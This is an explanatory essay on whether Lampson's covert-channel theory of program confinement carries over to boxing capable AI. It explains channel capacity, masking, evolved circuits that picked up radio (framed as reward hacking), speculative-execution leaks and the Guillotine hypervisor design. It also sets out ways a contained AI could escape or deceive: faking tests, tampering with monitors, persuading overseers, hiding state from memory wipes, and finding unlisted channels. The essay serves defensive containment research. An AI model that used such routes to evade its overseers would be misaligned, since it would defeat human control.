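# Where the covert-channel analogy misleads for boxing capable AI

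## What confining a program means, and how the idea was applied to AI

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it can pass information to nobody except the person who called it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to do this with a program that the caller has no reason to trust. The theory of covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody built them for that purpose, grew out of his note. Decades later, writers on AI safety applied the theory to "boxing" a powerful AI, which means running it in isolation, with restricted and supervised inputs and outputs.

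People who confine an ordinary program and people who box an AI both want to use a program and worry about what else it will do. But a method that works on a billing program may fail on a system that can reason about its own confinement and talk to the people who run it, and critics of the comparison say it does.

### The caller, the service and the owner

Lampson's setting has three parties. The customer, or caller, has data to process. The service is the program that processes it. The owner is the person the program belongs to, and the service might send them the customer's data. For example, a customer might enter earnings, debts and medical costs into a program that calculates income tax, get a figure back, and want to be sure that the owner learns none of this.

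Ordinary access control does not give that assurance. Lampson thought designers already knew well enough how to stop a service from reading files it doesn't need. But a service needs some data to do its job, and once the tax program has the customer's earnings, it can try to pass them on.

According to Lampson, a service can harm its customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the customer's data. Bad work leaves evidence, such as a wrong tax figure, that the customer can use to ask for compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad work short of certifying the program, so he set that problem aside and wrote about leaks.

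He wanted to be able to confine any program, whatever its author had put into it. He accepted that some programs that work normally when unconfined would stop working under confinement, as long as no confined program could leak information.

### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the kind of path they use.

A storage channel is storage kept by the system that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. For example, the tax program might save a copy of the customer's earnings in the owner's directory, where the owner can read it later. Lampson also gave a less obvious example, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service that can only read the owner's files can use this rule to send information. It opens a file to signal a one and closes it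 to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the signal by checking whether it can open the same file for writing. Two more files, used the same way, signal when a new digit is ready and when the receiver has read it, so the service can send a message of any length without permission to write anything.

Legitimate channels are outputs the program is meant to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the program's owner must get a copy of. If the tax program charges $20.37 when $20.36 was due, the extra cent can be a signal to the owner.

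Lampson defines a covert channel as a path not intended to carry information at all, such as a service's effect on system load. The tax program computes heavily for one second and idles the next, which slows everything else on the machine in a pattern. Another program belonging to the owner, running at the same time, can detect the pattern by measuring its own speed.

The terms have changed since 1973. Security researchers now tend to count storage channels as covert too, and they treat a message hidden in a legitimate output as a separate subject, information hiding. For example, Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides, keeps Lampson's three headings but moves locks to the covert channels, alongside system load and power consumption. Lampson's original classification is more useful for a comparison with AI because it counts the permitted output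 among the places where a leak can happen.

### Bits and capacity

How much a channel can leak depends on how many signals the receiver can tell apart. If there are N, one use of the channel carries log2 N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. A lamp that is either on or off carries 1 bit. Eight distinguishable prices carry 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A nine-digit taxpayer number is one of a billion possibilities, and log2 of a billion is just under 30, so thirty on-or-off signals are enough to send it.

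A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits per use or per second. Noise lowers the capacity. If the receiver randomly misreads 11 in 100 on-or-off signals, the capacity drops from 1 bit per use to about half a bit, and the sender has to spread the message over more signals so that the receiver can correct the errors.

Noise alone therefore does not close a channel. Lampson made this point about system load. A suitable code will get the data through reliably however slightly the service affects performance, as long as the effect is not zero. A weak signal only slows the sender down. At one bit a minute, the taxpayer number takes half an hour, and a page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, takes eleven days. Whether that is slow enough depends on what the customer is hiding and how long the program runs.

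### Lampson's rules

The rules start from the observation that a confined program must have no memory from one call to the next. Otherwise the tax program could record the earnings and hand them over when its owner next ran it.

Given that, it is enough to forbid the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and called it quite impractical. The trick with the locked files uses only innocent-looking requests to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs, so total isolation would have to forbid those requests too. Even a program that makes no explicit requests still takes its turn on the processor, and other programs can notice.

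His next rule, transitivity, is less strict and lets a confined program call another program that is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it to identify and block every channel. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed a rule called masking, which requires the caller to determine everything that the program puts into them. A customer who finds strict blocking too inefficient and can tolerate a small leak may settle for a limit on the capacity of the covert channels.

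Lampson thought the number of channels in a supervisor was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anybody would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His six examples covered the full range he had been able to think of, and he took them to be enough for what he described as a plausibility argument.

### How the idea reached AI

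People suggested confining dangerous machines before they borrowed from Lampson's work on confining programs. In 1986, Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine machines of more than human ability, examine their results and use them safely. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), dates an objection by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge to 1993. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be like about half a minute for the masters. Vinge argued that, over some years of this, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to release.

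The talk of leaks came from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was not doing information theory. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave, describes him comparing several routes to machines that could go on extending their own intelligence, and betting on simulated evolution. If AI is going to evolve inside a simulated world, the simulation can also serve as its container. Chalmers's ideal was a "leakproof singularity" (a singularity is a runaway growth in machine intelligence). The designers would set up the laws of the simulated world so that nothing done inside it could let the AI escape. He summed this up as "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people out of a simulation.

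In the paper that followed in 2010, Chalmers granted that a fully leakproof system is impossible, or else pointless. To be useful or interesting, the AI must affect the people outside. They must at least observe it, and observation already lets information out of the box. Presumably they can also let the system out, so a system that understood them well enough could act in ways that made them choose to. Chalmers concluded that the designers must also stop information from leaking *in*. They should not converse with the AI and should leave as few clues as possible to their own existence and psychology.

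Although he popularized the term "leakproof", he thought even this would almost certainly fail for a system far beyond human intelligence. He still recommended it for earlier and weaker systems, so that people could watch an AI for a while before giving it any control over their world.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the link to Lampson explicit in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), where he set out to formalise Chalmers's problem by restating Lampson's. He defined the "AI confinement problem" as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement has approved the exchange. He also carried over Lampson's confinement rules.

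Yampolskiy's version of the problem differs from Lampson's in several ways. Lampson worried about data going out, whereas "exchange" covers both directions and so includes Chalmers's worry about what the AI learns. In 1973 the feared recipient was the program's owner, who had an interest in the customer's data; in Yampolskiy's version it is everything outside the box. Lampson's customer was also protecting a secret, while the authority in charge of an AI is protecting itself and everybody else from the program.

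Yampolskiy claimed only that a more secure confinement protocol might delay harm from an AI while people benefited from it. His paper, which brought Lampson's theory to AI, dealt with persuasion as well as hidden signals. According to a later summary in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), it includes a protocol meant to be safe against hidden messages, a ranking of kinds of communication by how much information they share, a notion of "safe questions" to put to an AI, and an analysis of social engineering, the security term for attacks that work by manipulating people.

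### What an AI box is for

Babcock and colleagues use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. The barriers they propose should stop an AI from faking test results, tampering with the systems that monitor it, hiding dormant copies of itself in device firmware, or breaking into computers on the internet. They see the box as a temporary tool for testing and developing AI systems until those systems are safe for better reasons, such as having learned what people value.

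This is a broader task than Lampson's. Babcock and colleagues point out that cutting a laboratory off from the internet does not protect the tests run inside it. An AI that faked a test would be doing what Lampson called bad work. He set that injury aside partly because it leaves the customer with evidence, but a well-faked safety test would leave the customer with a reassuring result.

In practice, the measures still overlap with Lampson's. The Alignment Forum's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists physical isolation with no control over machinery, limits on what passes between the AI and people, and periodic resets of the AI's memory, which amount to Lampson's memoryless rule. It also lists building the AI as an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions.

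### The analogy as an argument

Lampson's theory appeals to people worried about very intelligent programs because he set out to confine an arbitrary program. If the rules achieve that, the program's intelligence makes no difference, because a cleverer sender can use a channel up to its capacity but cannot exceed it. The argument for applying the method to AI rests on four premises.

1. The people running the box can list its channels.
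2. Harm travels only by unauthorised paths.
3. They know what must not get out, and to whom.
4. The caller can fix the authorised output in advance.

If all four hold, the supervisors can close or narrow each unauthorised path on the list and specify what passes along the authorised one. The only remaining risk is then whatever small leak they have agreed to tolerate.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for the tax program. The secret is the customer's data, and the program's owner must not get it. The answer goes to the customer, who supplied the data, so by definition it is not a leak. The customer can work out the right bill from a published price list. Only the list of channels has to be taken partly on trust, as Lampson himself acknowledged.

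Critics of the analogy claim that capable AI differs in four ways, each of which denies one of the premises. The first is that a capable model can find channels nobody thought of, so people cannot list them all. The second is that a model can persuade people through the output the box permits, so harm does not need an unauthorised path. The third is that supervisors who do not know an AI's goals cannot say which information is dangerous for it to have or who would act on it. The fourth is that people ask an AI open-ended questions because they do not have the answers, so they cannot specify the output in advance.

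These objections come from different authors and are independent of one another. Someone could trust a careful engineer to find every channel in a machine and still think that conversation would defeat the box, or could worry about the machine's channels but not about conversation.

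## The 1973 billing program: how masking and capacity limits work

The bill can't simply be removed, because the owner of the tax program expects payment. Some number has to pass from the customer's job to the owner, even though the owner must not learn the customer's data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it takes a further rule, which makes sense only once the simpler leaks are closed.

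### The rules in order

The ban on memory comes first because restricting the program during the customer's call cannot stop it from leaking data later, when its owner calls it. Lampson thought most systems of the time made this rule easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if it keeps no variables between calls and uses none from outside itself.

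A memoryless program can still leak while it runs. It can send its owner a message through the system's facility for communication between programs. It can also create a temporary file and let the owner read the data before the job ends and the system destroys the file. Both methods require calling another program, even if only the supervisor, so total isolation stops them by forbidding all such calls. But Lampson regarded creating a temporary file as legitimate, and forbidding it would unreasonably limit what a service can compute.

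Transitivity gives some of that freedom back by letting a confined program call other programs, as long as they run confined too. This is possible because confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. The same sorting routine can run confined when the tax program calls it and unconfined when somebody else does. Confining everything the tax program calls stops it from passing the earnings to a routine that could leak them.

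The chain ends at the supervisor. Lampson says the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The supervisor deserves this trust only if its designers have dealt with each channel it provides. Lampson thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to close once somebody had found the storage. With the file lock, for example, when the owner's program tries to write to a file that the tax program is reading, the supervisor can make a copy for the tax program to go on reading. The owner's program then succeeds every time it tries to open the file, so it can't tell whether the tax program is reading it.

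That leaves the bill and the load on the machine. The supervisor can't remove either channel, since the owner is entitled to a bill and every running program uses the machine. Masking leaves both channels open but lets the customer, rather than the program, choose what goes into them. For the load, the customer can specify how heavily the program should use the processor, but a program written to leak will ignore the specification. The supervisor must therefore make the program's behaviour match it, for instance by slowing the program down or by generating disk activity that serves no other purpose.

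### Letting the customer write the bill

Lampson pointed out that industry already lets customers determine their own bills, though he admitted the idea seems absurd at first. A factory that needs steel works out the price from the supplier's published terms and sends a purchase order for that amount, which the supplier can accept or reject. Similarly, the owner of the tax program can publish a price list from which the customer computes the bill, and the service can reject the call. A trusted intermediary could even compute the bill automatically.

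Suppose first that the program can set the bill to any amount from $0.00 to $999.99. That makes 100,000 possible bills, so each one can leak up to log2 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The program can write five digits of the customer's taxpayer number as the price, so that $123.45 stands for 12345. Two bills are enough for all nine digits. The program can't store which half it sent last time, but it can use the date on the tax return to choose which half to send.

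Now suppose the owner offers eight fixed tariffs and the program picks one. This restriction reduces the leak but doesn't end it, because each bill still carries 3 bits. The taxpayer number is just under 30 bits, so leaking it takes ten bills.

If the customer computes the bill, the program can send only one possible bill. That bill carries log2 1 = 0 bits of information from the program, however often the program runs.

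| Who sets the bill | Bills the program can choose from | Bits per bill | Bills needed for a taxpayer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program, to the cent, up to $999.99 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 2 |
| The program, from fixed tariffs | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| The customer, from a price list | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

A customer who only checks the bill gets partial protection. If the customer knows roughly what the job should cost and will dispute any bill that is more than ten cents too high or too low, the program can still charge any of 21 amounts. Each bill can then carry 4.4 bits, so the program can leak the taxpayer number in seven reasonable-looking bills.

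The owner can learn something from the bill even if the program leaks zero bits. If the price is ten cents for every source of income, the owner can work out how many sources the customer has. But the customer can see this from the price list before handing over any data and decide whether the service is worth it. Masking prevents the program from leaking anything beyond what the customer has agreed to reveal.

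If the program can refuse a job after reading the earnings, its decision can leak up to one bit about them. To avoid this, the customer can require the owner to accept or refuse the job based on its price and description, before the program sees the data.

There may also be a second bill, for the computer time the program uses. If the owner pays it, the program can encode a message in the amount of time it uses. Lampson's solution is for the customer to pay this bill instead.

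### How much a delay can carry

The program sends one bill per call, but it affects the machine for as long as it runs, so the capacity of the channel through the machine is a rate. Suppose the tax program divides its work within a single call into jobs, each lasting one or two seconds, and the owner's program can tell when each job ends. A one-second job stands for 0 and a two-second job for 1. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, credit this example, which they give in "ticks" instead of seconds, to the security researcher Jonathan Millen.

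A job carries at most one bit and takes at least one second, so the capacity cannot be more than one bit per second. To find it exactly, count the different messages that fit into exactly t seconds, and call that number N(t). The last job in a message took either one second or two. If it took one, the jobs before it filled t − 1 seconds, and if it took two, they filled t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

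The counts for the first five seconds are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which are Fibonacci numbers, and after ten seconds there are 89 possible messages. Over a long run the count grows by nearly the same factor every second. Call the factor x and put x^t in place of N(t):

x^t = x^(t − 1) + x^(t − 2)

Dividing through by x^(t − 2) gives

x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618

Each extra second multiplies the number of possible messages by 1.618, so the capacity is log2 1.618, or about 0.69, bits per second. After 44 seconds there are about 1.13 billion possible messages, enough to give every nine-digit taxpayer number its own message.

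To reach the full rate, the sender has to code its message so that about 62% of the jobs are short. A sender that uses short and long jobs equally often sends one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.67 bits per second. *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* (Moskowitz, 1990) considers a cruder scheme that sends 0.5 bits per second because the sender and receiver spend a fixed two seconds on every signal. The best possible code is about 0.19 bits per second faster than this scheme.

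The limit depends on the fact that only two lengths can be told apart. If the program can stop at any tenth of a second between 1.0 and 2.0, and the owner's program can time it that finely, there are eleven distinguishable lengths, and the same method of counting gives about 2.4 bits per second, more than three times as much. To hold the channel to 0.69 bits per second, a supervisor must ensure that nobody outside can observe any length other than one or two seconds. It can also hold back every job until two seconds have passed, so that all jobs look the same and the channel carries nothing, but every one-second job then takes twice as long.

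Real systems are more complicated, but the calculation is much the same. The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels describes Millen's general method. The analyst draws a diagram of the channel's states, such as "file locked" and "file unlocked", and measures how long the system takes to send each signal from each state. For a file lock, this gives four times and a pair of equations like the one above. The capacity is log2 of the largest x that solves them.

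Other people's programs can affect how much a covert channel carries, which makes its capacity harder to measure. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) uses an example that amounts to three people sharing a switch. One flips it to send a message, another looks at it, and the third flips it for unrelated reasons. If the observer knows how often the third person has flipped the switch, each look can yield one bit. If the observer doesn't know, and the third person's total is as likely to be odd as even, a look yields nothing. The switch's capacity can therefore be anywhere from zero to one bit per look, depending on the third person's flips and what the observer knows about them.

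In the guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the analyst calculates a channel's worst-case rate, as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves. Other programs can reduce the rate by as much as 75%, but they won't always be running.

### What it costs to close a channel

Lampson considered enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but warned that its cost might be high. The security researcher Steven Lipner was more pessimistic in a 1975 comment on Lampson's note. He wrote that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (reproduced in Hook's 2007 university lecture slides, *Confinement*).

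Computers are efficient largely because programs share them. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the early time-sharing system Multics, describes a colleague's demonstration of a channel that worked through the system's memory management. It concludes that any resource shared on demand is a channel, because what one program does can affect whether another has to wait. Closing the memory channel would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads, and closing the one through the processor would have required allotting processor time in advance, whether or not a program had any use for it.

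Adding noise also has a drawback, because it slows replies for everyone. Moskowitz and Miller suggest that a computer could start background work whenever it became quiet enough for the channel to exceed an agreed capacity. In their model, if competing work delays every user's replies by an extra second on average, the crude scheme with two-second turns carries about 0.22 bits per second instead of 0.5.

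Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, studied this trade-off in a database where an update goes through only if every participant agrees. A leaking program can send a one by refusing an update and a zero by agreeing to it. The system can blur the signal by making the other participants refuse at random. By their formulas, if 13 others each refuse one time in ten, the capacity falls from 1 bit per update to about 0.15. But when nobody is leaking and all 15 participants refuse at that rate, a user has to submit an update nearly five times, on average, before it goes through. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that in many practical systems, designers can never entirely eliminate covert channels.

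### Finding the channels and setting a limit

Before a supervisor can control a channel, somebody has to find it. The computer scientist Richard Kemmerer made the search more systematic with his shared resource matrix, published in 1983. The analyst makes a table of everything that programs on the system share and of every operation they can perform, and marks which operations can change each item and which can reveal its state. If one program can change an item and another can detect the change, and the two are not supposed to communicate, the item is a possible channel. Applied to three of Lampson's leaks, the reasoning looks like this:

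| Shared item | How the service changes it | How the owner's program detects the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on a file | Opens or closes the file | Tries to open the file for writing |
| Temporary file | Creates or deletes it | Tests whether it exists |
| Processor time | Computes or idles | Times its own work |

Some of the marks are harmless. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* examines one UNIX system in which a program can send a signal by creating files until the system's table of open files is full. Another program will notice this when it tries to open a file. Starting a new copy of a program changes only a counter in this table, which is no use for signalling. The analyst has to find a way to use each candidate before counting it as a channel.

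Analysts can also miss channels. In his 1999 retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that people liked Kemmerer's method because they could apply it with only a summary of the system's commands, although he didn't recommend doing so. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* advises analysts to examine the source code as well, because informal descriptions of a system may leave channels out.

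Some channels come from sensible design decisions. UNIX doesn't remove a directory that has files in it. On a system that handles secrets, a program without clearance can try to remove a directory and learn from the result whether a program with clearance has put files there. Multics let users remove full directories, so it didn't have this channel. The designers of a UNIX system can't simply copy Multics, because existing programs may rely on the removal failing.

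In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued a standard for evaluating secure computers, generally known as the Orange Book, which made this kind of analysis a condition for its higher ratings. Developers who wanted a B2 rating had to search thoroughly for storage channels and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one they found. For B3 they had to include timing channels, and for A1, the highest rating, they had to use formal methods. A chapter of the standard, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, suggests how to judge the rates:

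- More than 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the Department saw no sense in calling a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device printed.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

By these figures, the channel with one-second and two-second jobs is acceptable in most settings, though the system should be able to record the channel's use. Yet the channel can leak one taxpayer number in 44 seconds, and a million in about sixteen months. A rate limit therefore protects a large collection of data much better than a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is not a sufficient measure when the message is short and sensitive.

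Millen made a similar point about encryption keys, which he thought were probably the most valuable information on a system. At one bit per second, a 512-bit key leaks in under nine minutes. He also thought the upper figure was badly out of date. The terminals in question were teletypes, which had nearly disappeared by 1999, and researchers had since found hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were almost unavoidable. He stressed that the figures had always been only guidelines.

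The figures also apply to one channel at a time. Programs can use several channels in parallel, so twenty channels at 0.69 bits per second each could together carry nearly 14 bits per second. According to the guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the Orange Book neither required nor recommended that analysts account for parallel use.

### Clever programs and wrong answers

Masking suits Lampson's aim of confining an "arbitrary" program, because the customer who fills in the bill doesn't need to know how the tax program works. A program with eight tariffs to choose from can send 3 bits per bill, no matter how skilled its author was or how long it took to write.

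This holds only for the channels that the supervisor controls. A cleverer program might still find one that the designers missed.

The rules also give no protection against a service that fails to "perform as advertised". A confined tax program can calculate the wrong tax and still obey every rule, because the rules restrict what reaches the owner. The tax figure goes to the customer, though, who can use it as evidence of the error.

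Leaks are much harder to prove because, as Millen told Muehlhauser in an interview, stealing information through a covert channel leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. Millen's only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was that Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, had said at a workshop that they had happened but would not say more.

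This difference justifies Lampson's decision to concentrate on leaks, at least for a tax program. Another accountant can redo the calculation, and if the customer has paid too much, the owner can refund the money. These remedies fail if the customer cannot recognise a wrong answer, or if acting on it does damage that a refund cannot repair.

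## The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals: channels nobody listed

Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel in a real system, but he was writing about programs whose tricks were devised by a human. Gaps in the list matter more if the program can look for channels itself. An electronics experiment shows that even a search with no knowledge or plan can find a channel nobody listed.

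*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell had produced by artificial evolution, in which a computer tries many random designs, scores them, and makes new designs by recombining and altering the best ones. Bird and Layzell wanted to understand how animals and machines acquire new senses, and their paper has nothing to do with security.

### The task

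An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. A slow oscillator needs a large capacitor, and large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors.

He built a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches. Each setting of the switches wired the transistors into a different circuit, and a PC could change the setting in under a millisecond. The PC scored each circuit by measuring its real output instead of simulating it.

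In his first trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation. The search got nowhere, because randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate. So he also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise. The score became

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_target is 25,000 cycles per second. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so a steady output scores higher than an unsteady one. The constant k converts frequency into volts.

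A circuit whose output was at 60 cycles per second or below scored only *a*. Layzell chose this cut-off because British mains electricity hums at 50 cycles per second, and he didn't want to mistake the hum for oscillation. So he had considered signals getting in from the room, and had excluded the one he expected.

### What evolved

Layzell ran the search 20 times, and ten runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well but turned out not to be oscillators. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated.

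Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were radio receivers, amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The 20 readings behind each score took two thousandths of a second, which is about 50 cycles at the target frequency. The radio signal was apparently steady enough over that short time to earn a good score.

Nobody had supplied the aerial that a receiver needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as one. The tracks were connected to an open switch, which lets almost no current through, so the faint signal on them did not drain away. Bird and Layzell confirmed this with a simple test. When somebody held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

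The radio waves came into the circuit. The circuit held no secret and sent nothing out, so in Lampson's terms it did not leak. The case is closer to the inward leak that Chalmers worried about, which Yampolskiy's definition also covers. The experiment is good evidence that a search can open a path its designers had not considered, but it doesn't show that a search would find a path for sending data out.

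Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found some that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they used it as part of their wiring. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and mains filters.

Another researcher, Adrian Thompson, had seen something similar in the 1990s. He evolved a circuit on a small corner of a reconfigurable chip to tell a signal of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. An engineer would have used a clock, a counter, or a resistor and capacitor to keep time. The evolved circuit had none of these and instead used a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that normal design rules would have forbidden using.

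### Searching the machine instead of a list

Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulated circuit can use only the outside influences its designer decided beforehand to include, whereas a real circuit can use any physical effect that changes its score.

The same goes for a list of channels, such as one drawn from Kemmerer's table of shared items. For Layzell's board, a careful analyst would have listed the transistors, the switches, the power supply and perhaps the mains hum. To predict what happened, the analyst would also have needed to list the copper tracks, the PCs across the room and the soldering iron.

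More careful modelling might not have helped. Layzell's successful oscillators were nearly as hard to explain as the radios. A simulation failed to oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find in the board. When they swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The switches almost certainly played a part too, but the researchers could probe only their connections, not the circuitry inside them. They could not write down everything the circuit depended on, though it had just ten transistors and a modern processor has billions.

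This result may not carry over to an AI running on an ordinary computer, for two reasons. First, Bird and Layzell say that new senses can evolve only in a system whose parts have no fixed job and respond to many kinds of influence. A program can't rewire the transistors it runs on, and chip designers make each one behave as a simple on-off switch. Second, the evolutionary search scored every attempt. A program trying to signal to someone outside its box usually gets no such feedback, so it can't improve by trial and error.

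Neither difference is as large as it seems. A program's instructions still take time, draw power and heat the chip, whatever the designers intended. And developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task over and over and is rewarded for its successes, so it makes a great many scored attempts inside a real computer system. OpenAI has met the same problem that Layzell did. His radio circuits are an early case of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward without achieving what its trainers intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes reward hacking among its concerns.

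A capable model also has advantages that evolution lacks. It may know how processors work, and it can form a theory about the machine and test it, whereas Layzell's search found the radio signals by recombining switch settings.

### How the list has grown

Since 1973, researchers have found whole classes of channel that Lampson didn't mention.

One class of channel uses radio. A computer's memory gives off weak radio waves when a program uses it, and the program can send a signal by varying that use. Computers gave off radio waves in 1973 too, so Lampson could in principle have listed this class.

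Another class comes from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and starting them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's internal memory that another program can detect by timing its own work. Researchers made this public in 2018, after the affected chips had been on sale for years.

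*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) explains why ordinary processors are prone to leaks of this kind. The supervisor and the program it supervises take turns on the same hardware and leave data in the same internal stores. The processor's official rules stop the program from reading the supervisor's data directly, but the program can still infer some of it.

Chip designers added speculative execution for speed, and doing so also created a covert channel. A list of channels that was complete for one generation of processors can therefore be incomplete for the next, even if the analysts made no mistakes.

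### Rules for the worst possible program

A defender of the old theory can answer that Lampson's rules already cover the worst program anybody could write, however intelligent it is. A model's intelligence matters only where the list of channels is incomplete.

This is correct, and it is a good reason to keep closing known channels. But it makes the whole defence depend on the list of known channels. Suppose a machine has 30 channels and the supervisor controls 28 of them. This may be complete protection against a program whose author knows only the usual tricks. A program that can find the other two, however, can leak as much through them as their physical capacity allows, and nobody has measured that capacity.

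A capable model can also look for channels after it is inside the machine. In Lampson's example, the dishonest programmer had to put the trick into the tax program before the customer ran it, perhaps without knowing much about the customer's machine. Mickens and colleagues treat a model studying its own container to find a way out as one of the main threats, and they want to prevent it.

### Who receives the signal

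A leak also needs a receiver. The tax program's owner has a second program that can decode the signal, but a boxed AI may have no such receiver. If a model makes its computer's memory give off a pattern of radio waves, nothing leaks unless someone is tuned in.

This makes the more exotic outgoing channels less worrying, especially if the people running the box also control what equipment is nearby. It is less reassuring about incoming information, because Layzell's circuits used signals from PCs in his laboratory that nobody had set up to communicate with them.

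A model could also be its own receiver. Mickens and colleagues note that it might hide data in a processor's internal state and retrieve it later, which would bypass Lampson's ban on memory. Two copies of the same model might be able to communicate without agreeing on a code beforehand, since each could work out what the other would probably do.

A program that can take control of the supervisor also doesn't need an accomplice, because it can then use whatever connections the supervisor has. Lampson set this danger aside by telling the customer to trust the supervisor.

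### Proof instead of a list

If people can't be sure of finding every channel by looking, they might be able to prove that none exist. Mickens and colleagues give the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers used mathematical proof to rule out several kinds of programming error, including ones that let an attacker overwrite memory. Mickens and colleagues admit that this takes a lot of work, but think it worthwhile for software that has to contain a dangerous AI.

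Ruling out such errors does not close timing channels, because a program with no errors can still run faster or slower depending on what other programs do. The seL4 researchers have therefore worked on "time protection". The operating system gives each program its own share of the processor's internal stores where it can, and clears the rest before another program takes over. It also adds delay so that every switch between programs takes the same time. By 2023 there was a computer-checked proof that this works for a general model of an operating system, which is still some way from a proof for seL4's own code.

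With this approach, the analyst has to list every part of the hardware that can affect timing and show that the system either divides it up or clears it. If the list is complete, the proof covers even tricks that nobody has thought of.

But the proof applies to a description of the hardware, which may differ from the physical chip that runs the program. Chip makers have much better models than Layzell's simulation, yet they took years to recognise that speculative execution leaks information. A proof about timing also leaves out radio waves, heat and power unless someone has included them. The approach is still useful because it replaces an open-ended question about what a clever program might do with a factual question about the hardware. Engineers can test a chip against its description, and manufacturers can promise to build chips that match.

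### Hardware built for isolation

Mickens and colleagues propose redesigning the hardware. Their design, Guillotine, is a hypervisor, a supervisor that keeps the systems it runs separate from each other and from the machine. The hypervisor and the AI model run on different processor cores, and the model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. Because the two share no memory, the model can't use traces left there to find out what the hypervisor is doing.

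To use a network or a disk, the model writes a request in one small area of memory that it shares with a hypervisor core, which either carries out the request or refuses it. The hypervisor can also pause the model, read everything in its memory, and wipe any internal state where the model might have hidden something. Once the model is running, the hardware stops it from adding new executable code.

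Besides the chip, the design has six levels of restriction, from normal running to destroying the equipment by fire or flood. In between, the hypervisor can cut the model off from every device while keeping it running for study, or mechanical switches can disconnect the power and network cables. Seven administrators control the level. Five have to agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. A model that persuaded four of the seven could not get itself released, and the other three could still shut it down.

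Removing shared hardware is a better defence than trying to list everything that might leak through it. In effect, Guillotine builds much of Lampson's total isolation into the chip and then allows one supervised exception. The model can still send information through that exception by choosing when to make a request, and receive it by measuring how long the reply takes. The model and the hypervisor also share the building's power supply and air.

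The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. Mickens and colleagues assume that the model is already trained and in use. They leave open how the system should recognise dangerous behaviour, and assume that somebody else will supply the detector. They acknowledge that their argument is speculative, because the kind of AI they wanted to contain did not exist when they wrote.

### Letting the defenders search

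People who build a box can search it for channels before they put a model inside. They have the plans and the source code, and can repeat the search after every repair. How much this helps depends on how good they are at finding channels compared with the model.

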